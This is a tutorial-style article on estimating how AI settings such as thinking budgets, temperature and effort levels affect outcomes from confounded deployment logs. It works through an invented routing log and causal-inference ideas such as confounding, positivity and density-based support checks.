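# Estimating how a tunable AI setting affects outcomes when the logs lack some settings

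## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

A dose-response curve shows how the average outcome in a population changes with the amount of something, such as a drug, that every member receives. AI systems also have settings that vary by degree. The sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into a language model's choice of each word. The thinking budget limits how many tokens (word fragments) a model may spend on reasoning before it answers. Steering strength is the size of the adjustment an operator makes to a model's internal activations. Developers can also give a model more or less safety training. Operators want to know how success, cost or harm changes with the setting.

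The cleanest way to measure a setting's effect is to run the same requests at several values of it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model has a numeric reasoning-effort setting, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports results on eight reasoning benchmarks at values from 25 to 100. Over that range, the average response became 2.0 to 3.1 times as long, and length and accuracy both changed smoothly. When the model worked as a coding agent, accuracy improved overall but had plateaus and dips at intermediate settings. The developers chose the setting and kept the questions fixed, so differences between questions could not explain the differences in results.

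Benchmarks differ from the traffic an operator serves, and some outcomes, such as whether a user comes back, happen only once. Operators usually have plenty of logs of real traffic. But a person or a system chose the setting for each logged request, generally for a reason, and may never have tried some settings on some kinds of request.

### An invented log

Suppose that a service receives two kinds of request: 60% are easy and 40% are hard. A router, a component that inspects each request and decides how to handle it, sets the thinking budget in thousands of tokens. Its choices follow a normal distribution with mean 3 for easy requests and mean 6 for hard ones, and a standard deviation of 1.5 for both. (The normal curve is a convenience. Taken literally, it gives about 2% of easy requests a negative budget.)

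Easy requests succeed with probability 0.90 at any budget. Hard requests succeed with probability 0.60 + 0.04(a − 6) when the budget a, in thousands of tokens, is at least 3. At a = 3 this probability is 0.48. Below 3 the model runs out of tokens, and the probability falls by 0.40 per thousand tokens, to 0.08 at a = 2 and zero at a = 1.8.

Since the log is invented, its raw averages can be set beside the truth:

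| Budget (thousand tokens) | Hard requests, as a share of those logged at this budget | Raw average success in the log | True average if every request had this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.88 | 0.572 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.748 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.68 | 0.812 |

The raw averages fall by 0.20 between budgets of 2 and 8, while the true curve rises by 0.24. They move in opposite directions because the mix of logged requests changes with the budget, as the second column shows. Nearly every request logged at a budget of 2 is easy, so the raw average there is close to 0.90, the success rate of easy requests at that budget. Nearly every request logged at 8 is hard, so the raw average there is close to the hard requests' 0.68. The true curve uses the same mix at every budget, 60% easy and 40% hard, so its value at a budget of 2 is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.572. An operator who trusted the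 raw averages and cut every budget to 2 would see overall success drop from about 0.78 to 0.57.

Real data can show this pattern too. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers to MATH-500, a set of math problems, into tenths by length. Accuracy peaks at 93.3% in the third and fourth tenths and falls to 44.4% in the longest tenth. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) interprets a similar pattern in logic problems as a sign that the long answers belong to difficult questions.

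Difficulty may not be the whole explanation. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) warned that harder questions may need longer reasoning and also have lower accuracy. To control for difficulty, they generated 16 reasoning traces for each question and compared only traces for the same question. For most of their ten models, shorter traces were still associated with higher accuracy. But the model determines a trace's length as it reasons, and a trace can grow long because the reasoning has already gone wrong. A router sets the budget beforehand, so these comparisons don't show what raising it would do.

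### Potential outcomes and confounding

We need some notation to state the difference between the last two columns of the table exactly. For each request, Y is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), A is the logged setting, and L is the covariates, which are everything the log records about the request, user or model before the router chooses the setting. In the invented log, L is only the difficulty, easy or hard.

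The potential outcome Y^a is the outcome a request would have had at setting a. Every request has a potential outcome for every possible budget, but the log contains only one of them. For a hard request logged at a budget of 6, the log contains Y^6 but not Y^2 or Y^8. The estimand, the quantity the analysis sets out to estimate, is the dose-response curve E(Y^a), which is the average of Y^a over all requests as a function of a. The raw average E(Y | A = a), by contrast, covers only the requests that received a.

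The two differ when the requests that received setting a are unlike the rest in ways that affect success. A confounder is something that influences both the setting used and the outcome. In the invented log, difficulty is a confounder because it raises the budget and lowers the chance of success.

Confounding can arise in several ways in deployed systems. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe a router that sends harder queries to a larger model. The larger model may then look worse in the logs only because its queries were harder. The developer needs to know the average utility if *all* queries had gone to the larger model. This is the same kind of estimand as E(Y^a), with a choice among models in place of a continuous setting. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic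 Algorithms*, give an example involving a chatbot. If students with homework questions get more factual answers and are also more engaged users, facts and engagement will rise together in the data, but adding facts to answers about relationships may not increase engagement. Users' own choices can also introduce confounding. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of readers who like concise prose, choose a concise model and then rate it highly.

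### Three assumptions

An analyst can recover the curve from logs if three conditions hold, which statisticians call consistency, exchangeability and positivity.

**Consistency** means that Y = Y^a whenever A = a. If the router gave a request a budget of 4, the outcome is the same as it would have been if an analyst had set the budget to 4. Consistency fails when one logged number covers several different things. If a budget of 4 was a hard cap in January and a loose target in June, there is no single Y^4. A version of this problem arises in Kireyev (2026). *RAW* uses chat logs to measure whether users leave after a model refuses a request, and it treats all refusals as one treatment even though they differ in wording and length. It also assumes that one conversation does not affect another, which is only approximately true when the same user has several conversations.

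**Exchangeability** means that Y^a is independent of A given L. Among requests with the same covariates, those that received large budgets and those that received small ones would have done equally well, on average, at any common budget. The invented log satisfies this because the router chooses budgets at random within each difficulty class. If the router also gave larger budgets to users who complained of two failed attempts, and the complaints were not logged, the hard requests with large budgets would be harder than the other hard requests. Comparing requests with the same recorded difficulty would then no longer be enough to estimate the budget's effect.

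The log alone cannot establish exchangeability. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) stress that it can be assessed only through experiments or prior knowledge of how the data came about. An AI operator may be better placed to assess it than an epidemiologist, because the operator can often read the router's code and see which inputs it uses, whereas an epidemiologist cannot tell a doctor's reasons from a prescription. That advantage shrinks when users choose the setting themselves or when the router is a learned model that takes in the whole prompt. Frauen and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust for confounding in routing.

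**Positivity** means that every setting of interest can occur for every kind of unit. The conditional density of the setting, g(a | L), describes how often values near a occur among units with covariates L. Positivity requires g(a | L) to be above zero at every a of interest, for almost every value of L in the population. This is necessary because calculating the true curve requires a success rate for hard requests at each budget, and if no hard request can ever have a budget of 2, the log does not define that rate at 2. The condition covers only the settings of interest, so estimating the curve for budgets between 3 and 6 requires much less from the log than estimating it for budgets between 2 and 8.

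### Settings that cannot occur and settings that did not

In theory, the invented log satisfies positivity at every budget, because a normal density is never zero. But a log of 10,000 requests would contain only about 34 hard requests with budgets between 1.5 and 2.5, and about seven easy ones with budgets between 7.5 and 8.5. A log of 1,000 would contain, on average, about three of these hard requests and fewer than one of these easy ones. This is a *practical failure of positivity*, which means that the setting can occur for these requests but the data contain few or no cases of it.

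If we add a rule to the router that no hard request gets a budget below 3, the failure is *structural*, because even a log of a billion requests will contain no hard requests at a budget of 2.

In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) call structural failures deterministic and practical failures stochastic, and tie them to different problems. A structural failure is a problem of identification, since even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine the answer. A practical failure is a problem of estimation. More data may fix it, but a larger sample alone will not fill every gap when the covariates include a continuous quantity such as age. A statistical model can fill a practical gap using data from similar cases, if we assume that the model has the right form. For a structural failure, the analyst can leave out the units that could never have received the setting, ask about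 a different intervention, or settle for bounds on the answer. A model will also produce an estimate for a structural failure, but that estimate depends on the model's assumed form, which a larger log cannot check.

An empty cell in the data could mean that a combination is impossible or that it just didn't occur. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with a table in which all 15 people in one group were treated. It may be impossible for people in that group to go untreated, or each may have a 1% chance of going untreated, in which case all 15 would still be treated about 86% of the time. We need background knowledge to tell which is true. For a router, that may mean looking up whether there is a minimum budget and when it was introduced.

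Both kinds of failure affect only some units; easy requests, for example, often get a budget of 2. A setting can also be missing from the whole log. In the invented log, a budget of 15 is six standard deviations above the average even for hard requests, so effectively no request gets it. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, at least 99.6% of the conversations with each model that Kireyev studied ran at a temperature of 1.0, so other temperatures are nearly missing. Adjusting for difficulty cannot reveal the effect of a temperature of 0.3 when almost no conversations ran at 0.3. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, the temperature may well have varied because users could change it with a slider, but the site did not record the values they chose.

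### Where the methods came from, and how far they have reached AI

The estimators that deal most directly with such gaps come from research on children with HIV. In *Causal Inference for Continuous Multiple Time Point Interventions*, Schomaker, McIlleron and colleagues (2024) studied how the risk of treatment failure depends on the concentration of the drug efavirenz in a child's blood. Children on the same dose reach different concentrations because their bodies clear the drug at different speeds. An "ultraslow metabolizer" who takes every dose may never get down to 0.5 milligrams per litre, so the risk curve at that concentration describes a situation that cannot happen for that child.

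The starting point is g-computation, which uses a fitted model to predict every unit's outcome at a chosen setting and then averages the predictions. Schomaker and colleagues added a weighted curve, which changes the quantity being estimated wherever support is thin. *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (Bao and Schomaker, 2025) proposes giving each child the target concentration where the data support it and the nearest supported concentration elsewhere. It compares this feasible curve with trimming, an older remedy that drops units without support. Both teams tested their methods in simulations and applied them to data from the same trial.

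The case for using such methods in AI so far rests mostly on proposals. Frauen and colleagues argue that decisions throughout the development of language models are causal questions, and that developers seldom use causal methods to answer them. Their example closest to a dose-response problem is the choice of data mixture, the proportions of books, code, forums and other sources in a training set. They treat the mixture weights as the treatment, the data sources and training context as covariates, and the finished model's performance as the outcome. Retraining a model for every candidate mixture is often infeasible, so they suggest learning performance as a function of the weights and connect this to existing work on continuous treatments. They present the idea as a research opportunity and report no results for it. They also list weak overlap, their term for thin support, as an open question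 when a system uses logs to choose prompts or other text.

In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a study much like the one Frauen and colleagues have in mind. They trained 512 small models on different data mixtures and estimated how performance responds to each kind of data, given the quality of the available pool. But they drew the mixtures at random, without looking at the pool or at earlier results, which ruled out the confounding that makes logs difficult to use. They also estimated only local effects, within the range of mixtures they had tried, rather than the full response surface.

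Existing work on real, confounded logs covers treatments with only two levels. Kireyev studies whether the model refuses. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the user's chance of continuing by 3 to 17 percentage points. Athey and colleagues study features of content that are either low or high, and their method works only if the system logs a response that the user could have received but did not. König and colleagues write that causal methods have found "surprisingly little application" in observational studies that compare published models, and they suspect that missing data on how developers trained the models is part of the reason.

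As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied g-computation, or the weighted, trimmed or feasible curves, to logs of an AI system's settings. These methods have so far been used in medicine, and applying them to such logs is still a proposal. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) comes closest to a plan for doing so. It describes a controller that picks a language model's reasoning actions one step at a time. Under future work, it suggests g-computation as a way to estimate the effect of each step, and also notes that the controller could simply choose its actions at random.

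## Choosing the setting, the outcome and the covariates

The invented log had one setting, one outcome and one covariate. A real log may have hundreds of columns, and the analyst has to decide which one is the setting A, what counts as a unit, which outcome Y matters, which population to average over and which columns to use as covariates L. It helps to decide in that order, because covariates must be columns the setting does not affect, and the analyst can't tell which columns qualify before choosing the setting and the unit.

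### The amount requested and the amount delivered

For a thinking budget, a log can record both the number of tokens the operator allowed and the number the model used. The operator controls only the first. The second depends partly on the request, since a model uses more tokens on a hard proof than on a simple sum, and more again if it tries an approach that fails.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, recorded both. The study tested whether longer thinking reduces cognitive biases such as anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Kraishan gave four reasoning models 30 short decision scenarios and requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. All requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes them on to many companies' models. The models used these average numbers of thinking tokens per call:

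| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed under every ceiling, but raising the ceiling eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, increased its token use by only 42%. For GPT-5.1, the gateway converts a ceiling into a coarse effort level, and all three positive ceilings produced the same amount of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 tokens even when the ceiling was zero. When the ceiling was 1,024, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it.

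A plot of GPT-5.1's results against the requested ceiling would be flat above 1,024 tokens whether or not thinking affects them. Kraishan instead used the tokens consumed as the dose, and found no model whose bias reliably shrank as consumption grew. The evidence is strongest for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the ceiling changed its consumption, over a range from zero to about 800 tokens. The ceiling had little effect on consumption for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so differences in consumption on the same scenario arose mostly within the reasoning itself. The trace-length comparisons by Feng and colleagues have the same weakness.

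The right measure depends on the decision. An operator who is deciding what budget to request should use the requested budget as A, even if the model follows it loosely, because the model will follow it just as loosely after the decision. The operator should still log the tokens consumed, to check whether the request changed anything. A researcher who wants to know the effect of thinking itself needs to use the tokens consumed, and must then adjust for whatever makes consumption differ between equal requests. Schomaker and colleagues made a similar choice when they studied the concentration of efavirenz in the blood instead of the prescribed dose. That choice makes it essential to adjust for variables such as how fast a child clears the drug.

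Many current models take a named effort level instead of a number. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of developer documentation, describes the level as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The level affects the model's thinking, its tool use and the text of its answer. In July 2026, OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's performance as a curve across effort levels. Named levels have an order but no natural spacing, so an analyst must either estimate the effect of each level separately or assume how far apart the levels are.

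The meaning of the column can also change partway through a log. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* shows that newer Claude models reject numeric thinking budgets and accept effort levels instead, so a long log may contain both budgets and levels. A blank field means high effort on Claude Opus 5 but medium effort on Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic, the same effort levels produce different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

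### Several treatments under one label

*Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) made a comparison similar to the example of a budget that was a hard cap in January and a loose target in June. It compared cutting the model off at the limit with adjusting the probabilities of the next words throughout, so that the reasoning tends to finish in time. On problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 1,567 thinking tokens with the cut-off and answered 50.6% of the problems correctly. With the adjusted probabilities, it averaged 1,528 tokens and answered 69.9% correctly. A log that recorded only "about 1,550 tokens" would mix two treatments whose accuracy differs by 19 percentage points.

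Gateways can create versions too. For Claude models that take a token budget, OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* gives a formula that sets the thinking budget for "medium" effort to half of the request's output limit, within certain bounds. Medium effort therefore means a thinking budget of 2,000 tokens when the output limit is 4,000, and 20,000 when the limit is 40,000.

Changing one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, is a compound treatment because it also changes the wording, and the same change can be written in many ways. Researchers often credit the detail alone when the model's answer changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the rate was 14.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable. The 14.9% rate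 alone therefore doesn't show that gender caused the changes.

A model update can be a compound treatment on a larger scale. Suppose an update raises the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, rewrites the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and replaces the model's weights, and success then rises by five points. Those five points are the effect of the whole update. We can't estimate the effect of temperature alone from the log, because no request ran at 1.0 with the old weights and prompt. Adding the model version to L would not help, because each version ran at only one temperature, which violates positivity. Temperature might also matter more with one set of weights than with the other, in which case we must specify the weights when we define its effect.

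*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes overlapping changes of this kind to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in spring 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, and on April 7 it reversed the change. On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which it fixed on April 10. On April 16 it released a new model together with an instruction to write less, which it withdrew on April 20. If we estimated the effect of lower effort by comparing February with early April, the estimate would include the bug's damage. Comparing February with the weeks between March 4 and March 26 is safer, if nothing else changed. To isolate the instruction's effect, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and reran its evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

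Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the causal inference literature, all of which can be adapted to logs. An analyst can define the treatment more narrowly, for example by keeping only one model version and one method of enforcement, or can estimate the curve separately for each version and check that the curves agree. Failing that, the analyst can report an average over versions, which applies only to a similar mix of versions. When the log is large, it is usually best to try narrowing the treatment first, because the result then describes something an operator could do.

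### What counts as one unit

The unit could be a request, a conversation or a user, but it is a whole model when the setting is the amount of safety training. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* states that a treatment's effect on one unit must not depend on the treatment of others. Requests within a conversation often break this condition, because a poor answer to the first request can turn the second into a complaint. The budget for the first request then affects the outcome of the second.

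Usage limits can spread a setting's effects further. Anthropic tells users that higher effort uses up more of their allowance on Claude's consumer products. The *GPT-5 system card*, published by OpenAI in August 2025, described a system that switched users to smaller models once they reached their limits. Under such a system, a higher effort setting on one request could worsen the answer to a request hours later.

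If we take the user as the unit, the effect includes these spillovers, but there are far fewer units and each has a history of settings. A simple compromise is to analyze only the first request of each conversation. This removes spillovers within conversations but not those that come through usage limits, and the resulting curve applies only to first requests.

### Which outcome

The outcome should be what the operator cares about, but logs often hold only a substitute. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an AI judge that favors long responses. Without unbiased human labels, judging more responses only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. This bias matters more when raising the setting lengthens responses, because the judge's scores will then rise even if users gain nothing. Frauen and colleagues also warn that annotators may skip difficult or lengthy examples. If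 the setting changes how often they do, the labeled responses at different settings are not comparable.

If the outcome is whether users got a working answer, a blank answer counts as a failure. OpenRouter explains that on most providers, thinking and the visible answer share one output limit, and a model that uses it all on thinking returns no text. An analyst who discards blank answers as technical errors therefore removes failures that a large thinking budget may have caused, which makes large budgets look better than they are.

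Kraishan's data show that the choice of outcome can change the conclusion. As Claude Haiku 4.5 thought longer, the size of its bias stayed about the same, which suggests that thinking longer had no effect. But a score that also recorded the bias's direction drifted steadily away from the typical human direction, which suggests a small effect.

### Averaging over which population

The shape of a dose-response curve depends on the mix of requests being averaged. In the invented log, raising the budget from 4 to 8 helps only hard requests, whose success rate rises by 0.16. The overall gain is 0.064 with 40% hard requests, but would be 0.016 with 10%.

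In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the relation between reasoning length and accuracy also varies with question difficulty in real models. They sampled 64 answers to each question from three sizes of Qwen3, then grouped the questions by the share of correct answers. For "partially solvable" questions, with more than 25% and up to 75% correct, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct answer and fell when answers were much shorter or longer. Accuracy on easier and harder questions changed little with length.

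Part of that contrast comes from how the questions were grouped. A question whose 64 answers were all correct has perfect accuracy at every length. For the largest model, 94% of the easy questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, were of this kind. Like Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the study is also limited because no operator set the lengths.

He and colleagues counted only 25 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions as partially solvable for the largest model, compared with 82 for the smallest. Even if length had a large effect on those 25, a curve averaged over the whole set would barely show it. The population should therefore match the traffic the decision will affect, and the curve is worth estimating separately by difficulty. The analyst must also decide whether to weight requests or users equally, since a few heavy users can dominate an average over requests.

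### When a router sets the dial

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. When a router sets the budget, the router's inputs have arrows to both the budget and the outcome. The budget has an arrow to the tokens consumed, which affect the outcome. Difficulty also affects the tokens consumed. Any randomness the router adds has an arrow only to the budget.

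In this graph, the router's inputs are the only source of confounding between budget and outcome. If the log records all of them, adjusting for them makes exchangeability plausible. In August 2025, the GPT-5 router used the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit intent, such as a user writing "think hard about this". A user's wish for more thinking influences such a router through the text of the prompt, which the log can store.

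Prompts are hard to adjust for directly because nearly every one is unique, but many routers first reduce the prompt to a few numbers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference (2026)*, a survey, describes a router that chooses a model and a sampling strategy based on its estimate of a query's difficulty. If a router set budgets from a difficulty score plus random noise, adjusting for the score alone would be enough, because the prompt could affect the budget only through the score. The analyst would need the score the router computed at the time, because routers can change. OpenAI continuously retrained its router on signals such as users switching models, so the same prompt could have been treated differently a month later.

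A router without any randomness might give every request with a score of 7 a budget of 6. Comparing requests with equal scores then leaves no variation in the budget. Complete knowledge of the router ensures exchangeability, but positivity also requires the budget to vary among requests with the same covariates.

### When users set it

If users choose the setting themselves, the graph also needs a variable for the user's state of mind and circumstances. A user may raise effort because the task is important or because two attempts have already failed, or lower it to save time or preserve a usage limit. These reasons can also affect whether the user is satisfied or comes back, and the log may contain none of them. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium, most users kept the new default, and those who switched had some reason to. Requests at medium effort therefore came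 both from people who wanted medium and from people who never touched the control.

Jin and Syrgkanis analyze a graph like this for users' choice of model. The user's unrecorded state affects the choice and the outcome, but it has no direct effect on the output once the input and the model are fixed. This is because a system that keeps no memory of its users responds only to its input.

The same reasoning suggests that some outcomes are less prone to confounding than others when users choose the setting. If Y is whether generated code passes a fixed set of tests, the user's state can affect Y only through the prompt and the setting, so adjusting for the complete input would remove the confounding. The user's state directly affects outcomes such as ratings and return visits, so adjusting for the complete input may not be enough for them. Code tests lose their advantage if the analyst reduces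 the prompt to a coarse label such as "hard", because users may choose settings based on differences in difficulty within that label. Bounds can show how much an unrecorded reason for the user's choice would have to matter to change the conclusion.

### Which columns to adjust for

Analysts rarely know the whole graph. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, proposes a rule that requires less knowledge: adjust for every variable that is a cause of the setting, the outcome or both, and for proxies of unrecorded common causes. The rule excludes variables known to affect the outcome only through the setting. Applied to an AI log, it gives roughly this list:

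| Column | Adjust? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the request | Yes | Harder requests tend to get higher settings and fail more often |
| Task type | Yes | Coding and casual chat differ in both settings and success |
| User's history before the request | Yes | Earlier failures may prompt a higher setting and signal a harder task |
| Model and system prompt version | Yes | Defaults and quality both change between versions |
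| Date | Yes | Traffic and routing rules change over time |
| Random assignment that changes only the setting | No | It affects the outcome only through the setting |
| Tokens consumed and response length | No | The setting affects them |
| Later user messages | No | They respond to the answer |

A random assignment is left out of the covariates because, if some confounding remains, adjusting for the assignment removes variation in the setting that is unrelated to the confounder. The remaining variation is more heavily confounded. VanderWeele also warns against adjusting for everything recorded before the setting. Suppose that impatient users choose low effort, that users with vague tasks fail more often, and that both groups tend to open the help page before choosing a setting. Among users who opened it, the patient ones are more likely to have vague tasks, so adjusting for help-page visits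 creates an association between effort and failure.

Adjusting for a consequence of the setting can hide a real effect. In the invented log, hard requests succeed 8% of the time at a budget of 2 and 48% at a budget of 3. Suppose that only one in six finishes reasoning at 2, that all finish at 3, and that finished requests succeed 48% of the time at either budget. An analyst who compares only finished requests will find no difference, although the extra thousand tokens raised success by 40 points. VanderWeele notes that statistical tests generally cannot distinguish a confounder from a step on the path between setting and outcome. The analyst therefore has to know whether a covariate came before or after the setting.

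For user history, it can be unclear whether a covariate comes before or after the setting. VanderWeele gives the example of body mass index in a study of exercise and heart disease. Weight affects how much people exercise, and exercise affects weight, so a measurement taken before the exercise is the safer covariate. Similarly, a user's satisfaction both affects the setting and is affected by it, so the covariate should be the logged value from before the request.

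Difficulty is the most important covariate in the table and the hardest to measure. To measure it, He and colleagues needed 64 answers per question, but a log usually has one. Measuring difficulty by that answer's length or correctness would bring the setting's own effects into L. A score computed from the prompt alone would avoid this, and so would success rates from rerunning stored requests at one fixed setting. Both are only proxies for difficulty, and VanderWeele cautions that adjusting for a proxy usually, but not always, reduces confounding.

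## Checking which settings the logs support

A histogram of the logged budgets can make a setting look well covered even when it is rare for some kinds of requests. In the invented log, about 13% of requests have budgets between 1.5 and 2.5 thousand tokens, but nearly all of them are easy, so the log contains almost no hard requests with a budget near 2 thousand. We need to know how often a setting occurs among units with the same covariates, which is the conditional density g(a | L).

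Bao and Schomaker propose a check that produces one number for each setting:

1. Estimate g(a | L) from the logged settings and covariates.
2. Choose a criterion for how large g(a | L) must be for the setting a to count as supported.
3. For each setting of interest, compute the share of units for which it fails the criterion.
4. Plot that share against the setting.

None of these steps uses the outcomes, so an analyst can decide which part of the curve to trust before seeing it.

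### Estimating the density

If a router draws budgets at random from a distribution in its code, the operator can calculate g(a | L) exactly. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate it, and the available estimators have different requirements.

A **parametric** estimator assumes a shape for the distribution. It is usually a linear regression of the setting on the covariates, where the prediction gives the center of a normal curve and the spread of the residuals gives its width. This needs little data and would be right for the invented log, but it can be wrong at the edges of the distribution, where support is most in doubt. Suppose the router redraws any budget below 3 for a hard request. If we fit a normal curve to the hard requests, its central 99% will start at about 2.4, even though budgets below 3 cannot occur.

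A **kernel** estimator places a small bump of probability at each observation and adds up the bumps from units with similar covariates. It assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but the analyst has to choose how wide the bumps are and how similar the covariates must be. It works best with few covariates, because few units are similar on many covariates at once. Bao and Schomaker used one in a simulation with a single yes-or-no covariate.

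A **binned hazard** estimator divides the range of settings into bins. For each bin, a regression predicts the chance that a unit's setting falls there, given that it isn't in a lower bin. With bins one thousand tokens wide, a request with a budget of 3.4 thousand tokens contributes four rows, with a "no" for each of the first three bins and a "yes" for the fourth. If the predicted chances for these bins are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the probability that the budget falls in the fourth bin is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.205. Dividing by the bin width gives a density of 0.205 per thousand tokens.

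Bao and Schomaker consider this method safer than predicting each bin's probability directly, which is unstable for bins with few observations. The analyst must choose the bins, and with 20 bins, 10,000 requests can produce up to 200,000 rows. Bao and Schomaker's software reports this row count as an "effective sample size", which is unrelated to the effective sample size discussed later in this section.

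The **highly adaptive lasso** builds a function out of many small steps and penalizes their total size, so it keeps only the steps that improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. It can follow complicated shapes, but it needs more computation and enough data to reveal them. In their study of efavirenz, which had complete data on only 58 children, Schomaker and colleagues used a linear model for concentrations below 5 milligrams per litre, where the distribution was roughly normal, and the highly adaptive lasso above that, where the distribution was more complex.

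Everything that follows depends on the estimated density, so it is worth running the check with two estimators and comparing the plots.

### A fixed cutoff or a highest-density region

Schomaker and colleagues count a setting as supported for a unit if g(a | L) is above a fixed cutoff c, and they suggest 0.01 as one possible value. The same cutoff determines which units their weighted curve reweights.

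A fixed cutoff is a problem because density depends on the unit of measurement, so changing the unit can change which budgets count as supported even when the router behaves the same. In the invented log, a budget of 2 thousand tokens has a density of 0.0076 per thousand tokens among hard requests, which is below the cutoff of 0.01, so it is unsupported. If we record the same budgets in millions of tokens, the density becomes 7.6 and the budget is supported. If we record them in single tokens, even the most common budgets have a density of only 0.00027, so no budget is supported for any request.

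A fixed cutoff can also mislead when the unit stays the same. Suppose a third kind of request has budgets spread evenly from 0 to 200 thousand tokens. The density is 0.005 everywhere, so a cutoff of 0.01 would rule out every budget for these requests, no matter how many of them the log contains.

The problem does not arise for named effort levels, because g(a | L) is then an ordinary probability. A cutoff of 0.01 requires that at least 1% of similar requests used the level.

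For continuous settings, Schomaker and colleagues recommend plotting the share of unsupported units for several values of c. In their data, the plot changed little between c = 0.01 and c = 0.025. They also mention comparing g(a | L) with g(a), the density of the setting among all units. The ratio g(a | L) / g(a) does not depend on the setting's unit of measurement, but it can be high for rarely used settings. At a budget of 12, the ratio for hard requests is 2.5, even though a log of 10,000 requests would contain, on average, fewer than one request with a budget between 11.5 and 12.5.

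Bao and Schomaker instead set a separate density cutoff for each value of the covariates. They start at the most common settings and lower the cutoff until the settings at or above it hold a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. These settings form the highest-density region, which is the set of all a with g(a | L) ≥ g₉₅(L), where g₉₅(L) is the 95% cutoff. To find this region, the analyst evaluates the density on a grid of settings, sorts the grid points from most to least common, and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches 95%.

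Changing the unit of measurement rescales the density and the cutoff together, so the highest-density region stays the same. The region can also have gaps. If a router assigns similar requests a budget near either 2 or 8, the region will be two separate intervals, while an interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile would include the unused budgets in between.

The non-overlap ratio at setting a is the share of units whose highest-density region does not contain a. It ranges from 0, when the logs support the setting for every unit, to 1, when they support it for none.

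### The check on the invented log

For a normal distribution, the 95% region extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so it runs from 0.06 to 5.94 for easy requests and from 3.06 to 8.94 for hard ones. The 99% region runs from about −0.86 to 6.86 for easy requests and from about 2.14 to 9.86 for hard ones.

| Budget (thousand tokens) | Kinds of request without support at 95% | Non-overlap ratio at 95% | Non-overlap ratio at 99% |
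|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hard | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Hard | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Easy | 0.6 | 0 |
| 8 | Easy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | Both | 1 | 0.6 |

Only budgets between 3.06 and 5.94 are supported for every request at the 95% level. The 99% level widens this range to 2.14–6.86 but relies on rarer observations. The ratio jumps between values because the log has only two kinds of request. It would change gradually with more varied covariates.

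Bao and Schomaker found a similar pattern in real efavirenz data from 83 children. The ratio was close to zero for concentrations between about 1 and 3.5 milligrams per litre, whether they used 90%, 95% or 99% regions, and rose outside that range.

A high ratio does not always mean a large error. In the invented log, the ratio is higher at a budget of 8 than at 2, but the unsupported requests at 8 are the easy ones, which succeed 90% of the time at any budget. A model fitted to their smaller budgets would probably be right about 8 too. At 2, the unsupported requests are the hard ones, whose success rate drops sharply below a budget of 3, and a model fitted to larger budgets could easily miss that drop. In simulations, Bao and Schomaker also found that ordinary estimates stayed accurate at unsupported settings when the true outcome followed a straight line, but that errors grew there when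 it followed a logarithmic or wave-shaped curve that the model did not match.

### Where the 95% rule goes wrong

A 95% region holds 95% of a group's probability, however few observations the group has. The rule therefore counts a budget of 3,500 tokens as supported for hard requests in the invented log, whether the log has 10,000 requests or 100. About 270 hard requests would have budgets within 500 tokens of that value in the larger log, but only about three would in the smaller one.

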